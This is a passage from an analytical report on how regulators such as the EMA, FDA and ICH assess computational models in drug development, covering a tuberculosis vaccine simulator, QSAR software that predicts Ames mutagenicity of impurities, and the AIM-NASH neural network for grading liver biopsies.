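| Is the context of use clear? | Partly agreed | Nobody has established that interferon gamma predicts benefit. The plan leaves out the effect of antibiotics. |
| Is the risk assessment sound? | Agreed, with conditions | Risk is low to medium if the simulator only picks a middle dose, but medium to high if it helps set the whole range. |
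| Is the testing plan adequate? | Partly agreed | The only clinical data come from one RUTI trial. The analysis of uncertainty is incomplete. |

Satisfying all of these at once was hard. The EMA preferred that the simulator help choose a range of doses, which would be more useful than picking one dose between a known minimum and maximum. But it rated choosing a range as riskier, and a riskier use needs more validation than one trial can provide.

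Pappalardo objects that the team proposed using interferon gamma only to choose a dose, not to predict whether the vaccine works. That distinction is fair if the aim is only to rank doses by immune response, but a company chooses a dose so that its vaccine will protect people. If protection doesn't follow interferon gamma, even a perfect simulation of interferon gamma could lead to the wrong dose. Drug interaction models avoided this problem because regulators already accepted exposure as a guide to dosing.

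Pappalardo also asks why the agency wants evidence for 100 doses when it already has evidence for three. The figure of 100 is an exaggeration, but the complaint has some merit because a trial of many doses would be very hard to run. But an immune response may not rise steadily with dose. If the response to RUTI peaked at 12 micrograms, a simulator could match the measurements at 5, 25 and 50 micrograms and still miss the best dose.

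### One tool for many drugs

The advice on scope especially frustrated the developers. After telling them to narrow the context of use, the EMA criticised them for limiting it to vaccines made of whole or fragmented bacteria, and asked for validation with two other vaccines, *Mycobacterium vaccae* and MIP. Each request makes sense separately, because a narrow claim is easier to support, and a qualification that covers a single vaccine would be little more than case-by-case acceptance.

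According to EMA's *Workshop Report* (2026), the panel in Amsterdam saw this as a general obstacle, because the procedure assumes that a tool works across drugs, and QSP models rarely do because they are usually built for one question. Simcyp's 220 trials all tested the same few equations for enzyme inhibition. Therapeutic vaccines for tuberculosis are few, and some act on the patient's immune response while others act directly on the bacteria. A model's success in predicting the effects of one vaccine would therefore be fairly weak evidence that it could predict those of the next.

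The panel suggested qualifying parts of a model separately. That could work for a part that many models share, such as the one describing how a drug moves through the body. It is less promising for models of diseases with feedback, where a part that works well alone can give poor results when connected to the others.

Cost is another obstacle. In Silico World took a second model to the EMA. It simulates a million falls by a patient and uses a hip scan to estimate fracture risk. The developers wanted companies to use this risk instead of bone density in dose-finding trials for osteoporosis. They proposed to test the model on about 100 patients, four of whom had broken a hip. Even if the model had placed all four in the riskier half, a random ranking would have done the same about one time in 16. The EMA asked for a full-scale clinical trial. Musuamba Tshinanu reports that the applicant thought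 nobody would pay for one just to improve dose-finding, and no longer planned to seek qualification.

A PBPK vendor can spread the cost of validation over many customers, but a disease model may serve only one or two products. Its developer may also have to share the benefit. In *EMA multistakeholder workshop on Qualification of Novel Methodologies (QoNM)*, Gravanis and Vetter describe qualification as serving the common good and want qualified methods to be public and reproducible. This may be why large drug companies seldom apply for qualification. According to Musuamba Tshinanu, the EMA received 14 requests to qualify modelling tools over five years, about two from pharmaceutical companies and most of the rest from small firms.

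In Silico World attributes much of the resistance to the training of the EMA's advisers. It argues that most come from fields such as biology, pharmacy and epidemiology, where people trust observations more than deductions from known laws, and that device regulators, who also employ engineers, are more open to simulation. The EMA's new Methodology Working Party had one physicist among 21 experts and no computer scientists. More physicists and computer scientists would help with checking code. But an engineer would also want the tuberculosis simulator tested on more than one vaccine, and mathematics was hardly the barrier, since EMA staff had recoded a Bayesian model to assess Simcyp.

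### When two versions of a model fit the same data

More trials do not always settle a model's parameters. Suppose a company tests an invented vaccine at 5 and 10 micrograms and describes the immune response like this:

response = M × dose / (dose + H)

M is the largest possible response and H is the dose that produces half of it. The table compares three pairs of values, and a simpler model in which the response is always 1.9 times the dose:

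| Model | Response at 5 µg | Response at 10 µg | Predicted response at 100 µg |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 100, H = 45 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 69 |
| M = 190, H = 90 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 100 |
| M = 1,000, H = 495 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 168 |
| 1.9 × dose | 9.5 | 19.0 | 190 |

People's immune responses vary so much that a trial of ordinary size could not tell these models apart at the two tested doses, a problem modellers call practical non-identifiability. If a response above 80 is dangerous, 100 micrograms is safe under the first pair of values and too much under the others. Testing one more group of volunteers at a higher dose could tell the models apart. The earlier example, y = abx, is structurally non-identifiable, which no further data can resolve.

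At the Amsterdam workshop, some participants wanted modellers to check for both kinds before estimating any parameters, an approach they called "think before you fit", and wanted regulators to make the check part of qualification. Others replied that requiring every parameter to be identifiable would stifle innovation, especially in QSP, where an undetermined parameter is sometimes "a feature rather than a flaw".

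The simplest model in the table has one parameter, which the data determine well, but it probably gives the worst prediction because immune responses level off at high doses. Deleting M and H would make the model identifiable, but it would remove the part that matters most at 100 micrograms. However, a check before the trial would have shown that two low doses cannot determine M, in time for the company to add a higher one.

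The compromise was disclosure. For the invented vaccine, that means reporting a range of responses at 100 micrograms instead of a single number. But the range is 69 to 100 if the modeller stops at the second pair, and 69 to 168 after trying the third. The usefulness of disclosure therefore depends on how thoroughly the modeller searches, and the panel did not say how thorough the search must be.

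Searching is slow for an agent-based model because the modeller has to run the program, with no short set of equations to analyse. Testing a high and a low value of each of the 22 inputs in every combination would take 2²², or about 4.2 million, runs. At about a minute per run, this would take one computer about eight years. The developers drew random combinations instead. The EMA accepted this as a start but also wanted them to quantify epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge. Varying a patient's age and vitamin D level does not show whether the model's rule for macrophages is wrong.

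### Virtual patients

The developers planned to simulate 100 virtual patients at each dose of RUTI, whereas the trial had 12 comparable participants per dose. Simulating more patients reduces the random noise in the simulation but adds no information about real people.

The result also depends on which traits occur together. Suppose 30% of patients have low vitamin D, 30% carry many bacteria, and the vaccine fails only in those with both. It fails in 9% of patients if the traits are independent, but in 30% if the same people have both. If a published trial gives only the average and spread of each trait, virtual populations with either pattern could match its averages equally well. The developers could take only age and weight from the RUTI trial, and they based the other inputs on the literature. The EMA praised their work on the virtual population and accepted that the simulator would predict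 results for groups, not individuals.

At the workshop, Alexander Kulesza, speaking for a QSP group in the International Society of Pharmacometrics (ISoP), proposed clearer terms, in which virtual patients are simulated individuals, digital twins are a separate category, and a virtual population consists of either. Each may need its own kind of test. A modeller can test a digital twin of a real person, like Sanofi's virtual twins, by predicting that person's next scan. For a virtual population, the natural test is whether it reproduces the spread of results in a new trial.

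### Reviewing thousands of parameters

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 3,000 parameters would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and would still not have considered how the parameters interact. Sensitivity analysis shortens the list, as it did for olipudase alfa. But a parameter that seems to have little effect alone may matter in combination with another, and 3,000 parameters form about 4.5 million pairs.

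Kulesza's group proposes to organise the review as a pyramid. Reviewers start at the base by judging whether the model and its biology are plausible. They then assess how well it fits existing data, how well it predicts new data and how uncertain it is, and finally whether it is ready for regulatory use. The importance of each level depends on the context of use. The tuberculosis simulator does well at the base and has one trial as evidence for the levels above. The scheme is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough at each level. The group proposed minimum evaluation criteria in a March 2026 webinar, ISoP's *Towards best practices for reporting and credibility assessment of Quantitative Systems Pharmacology* (2026).

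### Rules in progress

The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance on QSP is narrower, covering only the choice of a first human dose, the lowest expected to have any effect. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the agency considers QSP particularly useful for potent products, including those that activate T cells or cause cytokine release, a surge of immune signals.

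For such products, the starting concentration depends heavily on how the developer defines a minimal effect. If a drug occupies half of its targets at 9 nanomoles per litre, it occupies 10% at 1 and 1% at about 0.09. A developer who sets the threshold at 10% would therefore start at a concentration 11 times higher than one who chooses 1%. A QSP model can help by simulating the steps between binding and the immune response, although its parameters may be hard to determine too. According to Al-Faruque, Moderna told the FDA that the draft gives little direction on how to choose the threshold, or on when a QSP model is worth its extra complexity over a conventional calculation.

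PhRMA objected that the draft uses the concepts of model influence and decision consequence but omits M15's ratings of low, medium and high, and doesn't explain how much validation each level of risk requires. It also said the proposed QSP study report would partly duplicate M15. AbbVie asked whether the FDA would come to expect a QSP model for first doses. The request to align the two documents is reasonable, since the FDA issued the final M15 the same month. But adopting M15's ratings would not answer PhRMA's main question of how much validation is enough, because M15 doesn't specify that either.

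The QSP guidance was still a draft in late July, and no final version seems to have followed. The FDA took 17 months to finalise M15 after publishing its draft, and at a similar pace it would finalise the QSP guidance in late 2027.

The EMA's planned guideline is broader and at an earlier stage. *EMA proposes new guideline on model-informed drug development* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the guideline would cover PBPK and QSP models, including identifiability, uncertainty and data quality, and that the agency planned a draft for 2026. The consultation drew 172 comments from 10 stakeholders. One of them, the VPH Institute, asked the agency to include agent-based models explicitly, as ICH does in M15.

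At the workshop, Canada's regulator favoured a general guideline with practical annexes for each type of model. Japan's regulator saw no immediate need for QSP guidance because the field is immature. The EMA intends to write a general guideline with annexes, covering virtual populations and the submission of code and data. In July 2026 its web page still described the guideline as "needed", and no draft seems to have appeared since.

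## Software that predicts whether an impurity damages DNA

Regulators have accepted statistical models that predict the result of a laboratory test on impurities more readily than any disease model. Every medicine contains traces of other chemicals, such as leftovers from manufacturing and products of the drug's decay. A few of these react with DNA and cause mutations that can lead to cancer. Since 2014, the ICH guideline M7 has let companies check impurities with software that works from the structure of the molecule. It was the first international guideline to accept such predictions in place of a toxicology study, according to Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity*.

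The software replaces the Ames test. In that test, technicians expose bacteria to the chemical on a plate with almost none of an essential nutrient, which the bacteria cannot make themselves. Only bacteria that mutate back to the normal form can grow into colonies, so extra colonies indicate a mutagen, a chemical that causes mutations. Laboratories usually count a doubling in colonies as a positive result. They repeat the test with enzymes from rat liver, because some chemicals become mutagenic only after the body has altered them.

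The test is simple, but many impurities are so scarce or unstable that nobody can isolate or make enough to test (Honma, 2025, *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*).

### The rule step by step

Under the current version of the guideline, ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a company first searches databases and the literature for cancer and Ames test results on the impurity. If it finds none, it runs two different kinds of prediction software.

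One program applies rules written by experts. Each rule describes a structural alert, a part of a molecule that tends to react with DNA, such as an epoxide ring. The other program is statistical. Its developers run an algorithm, which can be anything from a regression to a neural network, on thousands of molecules with known Ames results to find the fragments and properties associated with positive results.

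| Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Both programs negative | Treat the chemical as an ordinary impurity, with no Ames test |
| Both positive | Keep it below the limit for mutagens, usually 1.5 micrograms a day, or run an Ames test |
| One positive, one negative | The same, unless an expert gives good reasons to dismiss the positive result |
| One negative, one unable to predict | Ask an expert to review the molecule before treating it as ordinary |
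| Positive, but the drug itself has the same alert and passed the Ames test | Treat it as an ordinary impurity |

An Ames test result takes precedence over the software's prediction, whether the result is positive or negative. This is difficult to reconcile with Honma's view that the software, when correctly applied, is scientifically equivalent to the test.

According to EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), when one program cannot make a prediction, an expert can compare the impurity with similar molecules that have Ames results, judge from its chemistry whether it could react with DNA, or run another program of the same kind that does cover it. But an expert cannot replace the software, so a chemist who looks at a structure and sees no alert has not shown that the impurity is safe.

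Expert review matters most for classes of molecules that the programs handle badly, such as aromatic amines, which are common in drug manufacturing. The body can turn these amines into reactive nitrenium ions. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* (Furukawa, Ono and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate tool that estimates how stable the ion would be, which gives reviewers a chemical reason to accept or dismiss an alert when the statistical prediction is doubtful.

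### The OECD principles

ICH expects both programs to follow five principles that the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed in 2004. They appear in OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004):

1. A defined endpoint. Under M7, this is the result of an Ames test done by the standard protocol. A program that predicts "toxicity" would not qualify.
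2. An unambiguous algorithm. Developers should disclose how the program works. The OECD accepted that companies do not always publish this, but warned that secrecy would probably hinder acceptance.
3. A defined domain of applicability, the range of molecules for which the predictions are reliable.
4. Measures of how well the model fits its own data and how well it predicts new data.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

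The third principle is meant to stop a program from making predictions that its training data can't support. Lhasa Limited, a British developer, describes a simple way to apply it. If a new molecule contains an atom that isn't part of any fragment in the training data, the program reports that the molecule is out of its domain and highlights the unfamiliar part. This catches new fragments, but it can miss familiar fragments that behave differently because of how they are combined.

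Restricting a program to molecules in its domain helps less than one might hope. In the first phase of the blind tests that Honma and colleagues ran, only 14.5% of the molecules were in the domain of a Bulgarian program called TIMES_AMES. The program correctly identified 89% of the harmless molecules in that group, compared with 77% when it made predictions for nearly all the molecules. It found only about half of the mutagens either way, though the share of the strongest mutagens it found rose from 59% to 79%.

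The OECD explains in a note that the fifth principle is not a reason to reject a model for lacking an apparent mechanism. Developers should consider whether a mechanism could link the model's inputs to its predictions, and document any they find. This is a weak requirement, and a statistical program can satisfy it without anyone knowing why it flags a particular molecule.

Mechanism still mattered in M7. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) traces the alerts to the 1960s, when James and Elisabeth Miller proposed that many carcinogens are electrophiles, molecules that accept electrons and therefore bond with DNA. John Ashby later studied 222 chemicals and identified 18 alerts that correlated strongly with cancer in rodents. So regulators knew why structure should predict mutation before they accepted any program,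 but they didn't ask each statistical model to reproduce that explanation.

### Accuracy in blind tests

Developers' own tests can overstate a program's accuracy, because the test molecules often resemble the training data. Honma and colleagues cite a study at Roche in which four programs found 65% to 85% of the mutagens in published data, but only 17% to 43% of those among the company's own compounds.

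Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences could run a fairer test because it had access to thousands of confidential Ames results that manufacturers had filed under a workplace safety law. It sent developers the structures without the results and scored their predictions. The first challenge ran from 2014 to 2017, with 17 programs from 12 developers. After each of the three phases, the developers received the results and could retrain their programs. The first three rows below come from *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. The last row comes from *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity* (Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2023), which reports a second challenge with 21 teams.

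| Test | Molecules | Average share of mutagens found | Average share of non-mutagens cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge, 2014–15 | 3,902 | 57% | 78% |
| First challenge, 2015–16 | 3,829 | 58% | 84% |
| First challenge, 2016–17 | 4,409 | 57% | 80% |
| Second challenge, 2020–22 | 1,589 | 46% | 88% |

The average program missed more than four mutagens in ten. The second challenge attracted many newcomers, and teams that had also taken part in the first found 56% of the mutagens. Some programs did better than average. One developer's statistical program found 72% of the mutagens in 2015–16, though it gave no prediction for a third of the molecules.

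Honma puts the accuracy of many programs at about 85%, which is roughly how often laboratories agree on an Ames result. The comparison is misleading because only 14.5% of the molecules in the first challenge were mutagens. Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, points out that a program that labelled every molecule negative would have been 85.5% accurate.

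Uesawa used a better measure, the average of the two shares in the table, on which the always-negative program scores 50%. After Uesawa adjusted the scores of 109 models as if each had judged every molecule, the best scored 76.9%. It combined nine models, some of them neural networks, by majority vote, and was built at the university where Uesawa works. In Uesawa's overall ranking, the leading rule-based program, Lhasa's Derek Nexus, came sixth, so a program whose rules a chemist can read was not far behind.

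The laboratory results used to score the programs also contain errors. Honma and colleagues describe two aromatic amines that most programs predicted to be positive but that were officially recorded as negative. Both had produced small, repeatable increases in colonies that fell short of a doubling. Before the second challenge, experts reviewed 1,565 of the old test reports, concentrating on those that disagreed with most programs' predictions, and changed the classification of 60, or about 4%. Mistakes in the laboratory record therefore explain only a small part of the programs' errors.

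### When both programs miss the same mutagen

Requiring two negative results is supposed to make up for the weakness of each program. How well this works depends on whether the programs make the same mistakes.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 impurities, of which 150 are mutagens, about the same proportion as in the challenges. Each program finds 57% of the mutagens and correctly clears 80% of the other 850. If their errors are independent, both programs miss the same 18% of the mutagens (0.43 × 0.43), or about 28 of the 150.

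Now suppose the errors are correlated, so that the second program misses 72% of the mutagens that the first one missed. Both programs then miss 31% of all mutagens (0.43 × 0.72), which is 46. If the second program misses exactly the same mutagens as the first, 65 get through. The table assumes that false alarms overlap to a similar degree.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Identical errors |
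|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagens cleared by mistake | 28 | 46 | 65 |
| Harmless impurities cleared | 544 | 612 | 680 |
| Harmless impurities flagged | 306 | 238 | 170 |
| Mutagens as a share of everything cleared | 5% | 7% | 9% |

Two programs that tend to make the same errors also raise fewer false alarms between them, so a company may prefer a pair that usually agrees. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that an impurity is safe.

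The first challenge gives strong evidence that the programs' errors are correlated. Every program missed 18 of the 672 strong mutagens, and only one program flagged another 26. In the first phase, the average program missed 31% of the strong mutagens. If ten programs each missed 31% independently, all ten would miss about one in 120,000. In the challenge, every program missed the same one in 37.

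This is probably because experts write rules from published Ames results and statistical programs learn from many of the same results, so both kinds of program can miss a mutagen with an unfamiliar structure. Honma and colleagues suggest that the 18 may contain alerts that nobody had yet described. This also weakens the regulators' assurance, in EMA's questions and answers, that chemists understand DNA reactivity so well that a mutagen is unlikely to fall outside a program's domain.

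ICH asks for two methods that "complement each other", but it sets no test of whether they make different errors. OECD (2023) later added principles for judging single predictions and results based on several predictions. A direct check for shared errors would be to publish, for each commonly used pair of programs, how many known mutagens both miss. The Japanese institute has the data to do this.

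### Why regulators accept these errors

ICH derives its general limit from the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals in a study. It assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so it divides that dose by 50,000 to get an added lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. If the equivalent of 75 milligrams a day causes tumours in half the animals, the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day. The lifetime risk of cancer from all causes is more than one in three. ICH calls its method very conservative and says the real risk from an impurity at the limit is probably much lower than one in 100,000.

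However, this limit applies only to impurities that the company treats as possible mutagens. If both programs wrongly clear a mutagen, it falls under the looser rules for ordinary impurities, and ICH calls for no further testing for DNA damage at up to 1 milligram a day, about 670 times the limit. By the same straight-line calculation, a mutagen that just reaches the accepted risk at 1.5 micrograms a day could carry a risk of up to about one in 150 if taken at 1 milligram a day for life. This is close to a worst case, because most impurities occur in much smaller amounts and many mutagens are weaker.

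False alarms are cheap to correct. A company can run an Ames test, which costs far less than an animal cancer study, and a negative result overrides the software's prediction. If the company cannot get enough of the impurity to test, it can keep the amount below the limit. Sometimes it needs no measurements, as with thionyl chloride, which water destroys completely.

The question is also unusually narrow, because the program predicts only whether one standard test will give a yes or a no. Laboratories have run that test on many thousands of chemicals. Simcyp's evaluation used 220 trials and the tuberculosis simulator had one, whereas the first Japanese challenge alone had 12,140 test results. With that many results, regulators could measure how often programs were wrong without understanding each prediction.

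The software assesses only the structures that a company enters, so it does not protect patients from an impurity that nobody thought to check. In July 2018 regulators learned that the blood pressure drug valsartan from a Chinese supplier contained NDMA, a potent carcinogen from a class called nitrosamines, which led to recalls around the world. ICH had already excluded nitrosamines from the limit of 1.5 micrograms a day because they can be dangerous at lower doses, and the limit for NDMA is 0.096 micrograms.

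Many nitrosamines have no cancer data. For those that form from the drug itself, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan provisionally accept limits based on a scoring system, which gives points for structural features that affect how readily the body turns the molecule into its harmful form. Nitrosamines are potentially more harmful than ordinary mutagens and the data on them are far scarcer, and regulators have chosen a method that a chemist can work through by hand. An ICH group has been working on common limits since June 2024.

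## A neural network that grades liver biopsies

Regulators could count the impurity programs' errors by comparing their predictions with laboratory results. No such test exists for AIM-NASH, a neural network that grades liver biopsies, because the accepted answer is pathologists' judgment of what they see under the microscope. The EMA's committee for human medicines still qualified the tool on 27 February 2025 and announced the decision on 20 March, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025). It was the agency's first qualification of a method based on AI. FDA (2025) announced on 8 December that it had also qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

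PathAI, a company in Boston, makes the tool. It grades biopsies for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, and sometimes cirrhosis or cancer. Doctors called the disease NASH until 2023, so the tool is called both AIM-NASH and AIM-MASH.

### Scores that decide whether a drug worked

In most trials of MASH drugs, doctors take a small sample of liver before treatment and another some months later. Pathologists grade four features of each sample:

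| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat inside liver cells | 0–3 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of immune cells | 0–3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis | Scar tissue | 0–4, where 4 is cirrhosis |

The first three add up to an activity score. A typical trial enrols people with a score of at least 4, including at least one point for each feature, and fibrosis at stage 2 or 3. A patient usually counts as a responder if the disease has resolved without worse fibrosis, or if fibrosis has dropped by one stage without a worse activity score. A one-stage disagreement between pathologists can therefore change whether a patient counts as a responder.

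Such disagreements are common. In a 2020 study of 678 biopsies that PathAI cited to the EMA, pathologists chose the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which pathologists who graded the same slides twice repeated their own first grade in 37% to 74% of cases, depending on the feature.

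Grading errors are expensive for drug companies. Suppose a drug really reduces fibrosis in 30% of patients, against 15% on placebo, and the pathologist classifies four patients in five correctly. The measured rates would be 38% and 29%. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 9, so the company needs three to four times as many patients to detect it. Four in five is realistic, since the pathologists in Iyer and colleagues' study matched an expert consensus on fibrosis improvement 80% of the time.

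Trials often deal with the problem by having two pathologists read every slide and a third settle their disagreements. PathAI proposed having one pathologist read the slides with AIM-NASH instead.

### From pixels to a grade

The details of the tool and its testing come mostly from the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). AIM-NASH works in two stages. In the first, neural networks of the kind used to recognise photographs label each pixel of a scanned slide as a feature such as fat, scar or a ballooned cell. They learned to do this from 116,346 marks that 76 pathologists had made on slides from earlier trials. (Iyer and colleagues, most of them at PathAI, give 103,579 marks and 59 pathologists.) The pathologists also marked features easily confused with disease, such as the normal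 fibrous tissue around large vessels, so that the tool would not count them when staging fibrosis.

In the second stage, another network groups the labelled pixels into clusters, links neighbouring clusters, and predicts a grade from their arrangement. It learned from grades that ten pathologists had given to whole slides. Some of the ten would have graded higher than others, so the modellers assumed that

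grade given by a pathologist = the network's estimate for the slide + that pathologist's bias

Training estimates both terms, but the finished tool reports only the first. If one pathologist typically grades half a point too high, the bias term accounts for it. But if all ten make the same mistake, the network learns it, because nothing in the training data shows that it is wrong.

The estimate is a number on a continuous scale, which the software divides into grades. For steatosis, anything from 1 to 2 becomes grade 1 and anything from 2 to 3 becomes grade 2. Slides at 1.98 and 2.02 therefore get different grades, though they are practically identical.

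### What the pathologist may change

The pathologist sees the slide, the four grades, and a coloured overlay that marks where the network found each feature. The pathologist first judges whether the sample is usable and whether the patient has some other liver disease, then accepts or rejects each grade.

The workflow that the EMA accepted limits when pathologists can overrule the tool, although they are formally "fully responsible for final interpretation", in the FDA's words. A pathologist rejects the tool's grade only when it differs from their own by two or more grades, and the slide then goes to a second pathologist. If the two cannot agree, the first pathologist's grade is final. A difference of one grade counts as agreement, so a pathologist who sees stage 2 fibrosis where the tool reports stage 3 signs off on stage 3, even though a one-stage difference decides whether a patient has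 responded.

The EMA's rule is meant to reduce individual inconsistency, and it does. When several pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same 79 slides, they agreed almost perfectly. This was almost inevitable, because they all started from the same grades and could override only large errors.

### Tests against a panel

PathAI ran the main validation itself, with 1,501 biopsies from trials of the drugs obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. Two expert pathologists graded each biopsy to set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. Eight pathologists also graded the biopsies by hand, at least three per biopsy, and six graded them with AIM-NASH.

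The measure of agreement was the weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two sets of grades) / (average gap if slides were matched at random)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. PathAI had to show that the kappa for assisted reading was no more than 0.1 below the kappa for single pathologists. The EMA accepted this margin partly because the kappas for different pairs of experts varied by about that much. These are the kappas against the panel:

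| Feature | Single pathologist | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Assisted reading passed on all four features and was clearly better than single reading for inflammation and ballooning. It was no more accurate for fibrosis, the feature that matters most to many trials.

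The kappa for inflammation is lower than the one for fibrosis mostly because inflammation grades vary less from slide to slide. In an earlier test on 607 biopsies, the panel put 92% of them at inflammation grade 1 or 2, so two slides picked at random would have differed by only 0.63 of a grade on average. For fibrosis the figure was 1.23 stages. If AIM-NASH spreads its grades as the panel did, its kappas in that test, 0.41 for inflammation and 0.65 for fibrosis, mean that it differed from the panel by similar amounts on both, about 0.37 of a grade for inflammation and 0.43 of a stage for fibrosis.

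The advantage on inflammation is also less secure than it appears. In the earlier test, single pathologists scored 0.40 and AIM-NASH 0.41. In the larger test, the tool's score hardly changed, while the pathologists' fell to 0.30. The EMA asked why. PathAI answered that the second set of biopsies was larger and more varied, and that single pathologists had done about equally well on fibrosis in both tests. That is true but doesn't explain why their score on inflammation fell. The agency considered the matter sufficiently resolved. The advantage on ballooning is more convincing because it appeared in both tests.

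The EMA noted that a single pathologist is arguably the wrong comparison, because the tool is meant to replace a panel. At the EMA's request, PathAI compared assisted reading with a second panel, made by combining the single readers' grades. Assisted reading did slightly worse than this panel but stayed within the margin. PathAI (2025) nevertheless advertises the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". The FDA claims only that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, which is what the main test supports.

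### When the standard is itself an opinion

Agreement with a panel is good evidence of accuracy only if the panel is right, and panels disagree with each other. In a study that PathAI cited, two panels of three experts graded the same 100 biopsies, and their kappa for inflammation was 0.46. If their errors were independent, a perfect reader's kappa with either panel would be only about √0.46, or 0.68. (This rule is exact for correlations and approximate for kappas.) AIM-NASH's kappa of 0.42 therefore understates how well it grades inflammation. But some of the disagreement may be the model's own error, and we can't tell how much from the panel's grades.

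One reply is to look at patient outcomes, which don't depend on any panel. Iyer and colleagues found that the tool's continuous scores predicted how long people with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis went without their disease progressing. But the agencies qualified the whole-number grades, which carry less information than the scores they are derived from.

PathAI also used AIM-NASH to re-read biopsies from finished trials, without a pathologist. For pegbelfermin, the AIM-NASH readings showed a statistically significant effect that the trial pathologist's readings had not. For semaglutide, the response rose more steadily with dose than in the original readings, but the lower doses looked less effective. For resmetirom, the overall conclusion of a 966-patient trial stayed the same, but PathAI had re-read only about 780 biopsies at each time point, and the EMA could not tell how it had selected them.

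The EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions, which makes it less likely that the tool is biased towards finding that drugs work. But they are weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because nobody knows whether pegbelfermin really had the effect that only the tool detected.

### Other scanners and milder disease

AIM-NASH gives the same grades every time it processes the same image. PathAI advertises this as 100% repeatability, but a program that gave every slide grade 2 would achieve it as well. Scanning the same glass slide again is a better test, because each scan differs slightly. The table shows how often the grades matched:

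| Feature | AIM-NASH, same scanner on different days | AIM-NASH, three different sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The tool is far more consistent than people are. This helps in a trial, because a reader who always grades one stage too high still measures most changes correctly. PathAI aimed to show agreement clearly above 85%, but between sites it did so only for ballooning. About one slide in eight changed fibrosis stage because a different site had scanned it. All three sites used the same model of scanner, the Aperio AT2, so the EMA limited the qualification to that model. It advised companies to standardise staining and scanning as far as possible.

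Mild disease is a second weakness. Fewer than 1% of the 1,501 biopsies had no fibrosis. In separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, assisted reading had a kappa of 0.50, against 0.54 for single pathologists, and the uncertainty range extended beyond the 0.1 margin. Assisted readers correctly identified 9 percentage points more of the patients at stage 2 or 3, the usual range for enrolment, but correctly excluded 9 points fewer of the others. A trial that uses AIM-NASH would therefore miss fewer eligible patients but admit more ineligible ones.

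PathAI replied that regulators' own guidelines steer trials towards sicker patients, so the test biopsies resemble those the tool will be used on. The EMA accepted this argument for biopsies taken after treatment, but not entirely for screening, where many people turn out to have mild disease. PathAI promised to collect more such cases and compare the tool with a consensus. All the validation data came from the United States, and the EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

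### Does the pathologist catch the tool's mistakes?

People who see a machine's answer first tend to lean towards it, and PathAI's data show signs of this. Pathologists using AIM-NASH differed from its grades by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. The panel, which graded by hand, chose a different fibrosis stage from the tool in about 36% of cases. We would expect such a gap if seeing the grade influences the reader, although PathAI's study was not designed to test this.

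Pathologists lose little accuracy by deferring to AIM-NASH on ordinary slides. In the table of kappas, AIM-NASH alone did about as well as AIM-NASH with a pathologist, so the pathologist's review added almost nothing to average accuracy. Its purpose is to catch unusual slides. PathAI listed several kinds that were absent from the tool's development, including unfamiliar stains, tissue from other organs and biopsies broken into many fragments. The EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part.

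That reasoning makes the pathologist's review a condition of the qualification, but the EMA's opinion describes no experiment on how often pathologists notice when the tool is badly wrong. A simple one would have been to include slides known to mislead the network and count how many of its grades the pathologists rejected. The agency did foresee that a trial's results could mix the tool's grades with human grades for the rejected slides, and it advised companies to check whether a drug's effect changes when they use only the tool's grades.

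### What the overlays contributed

The overlays are the nearest thing AIM-NASH has to an explanation. A pathologist can see that the network has labelled a cell as ballooned and can disagree, which is impossible with a list of weights. But the overlays cover only the first step, and don't show why the second network scored one arrangement of scars as stage 2 and another as stage 3.

PathAI tested the overlays on 160 small image areas for each feature. Three pathologists judged whether the colours marked the feature correctly, and the success rate had to be clearly above 85%. The rate for ballooning was 87%, but the uncertainty range went down to 83%, so the study formally failed. Most of the misses came from one pathologist, who counted a group of cells as ballooned when the other two and the network did not. The EMA still accepted the tool, reasoning that the overlays were an extra and that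 ballooning is notoriously hard to judge.

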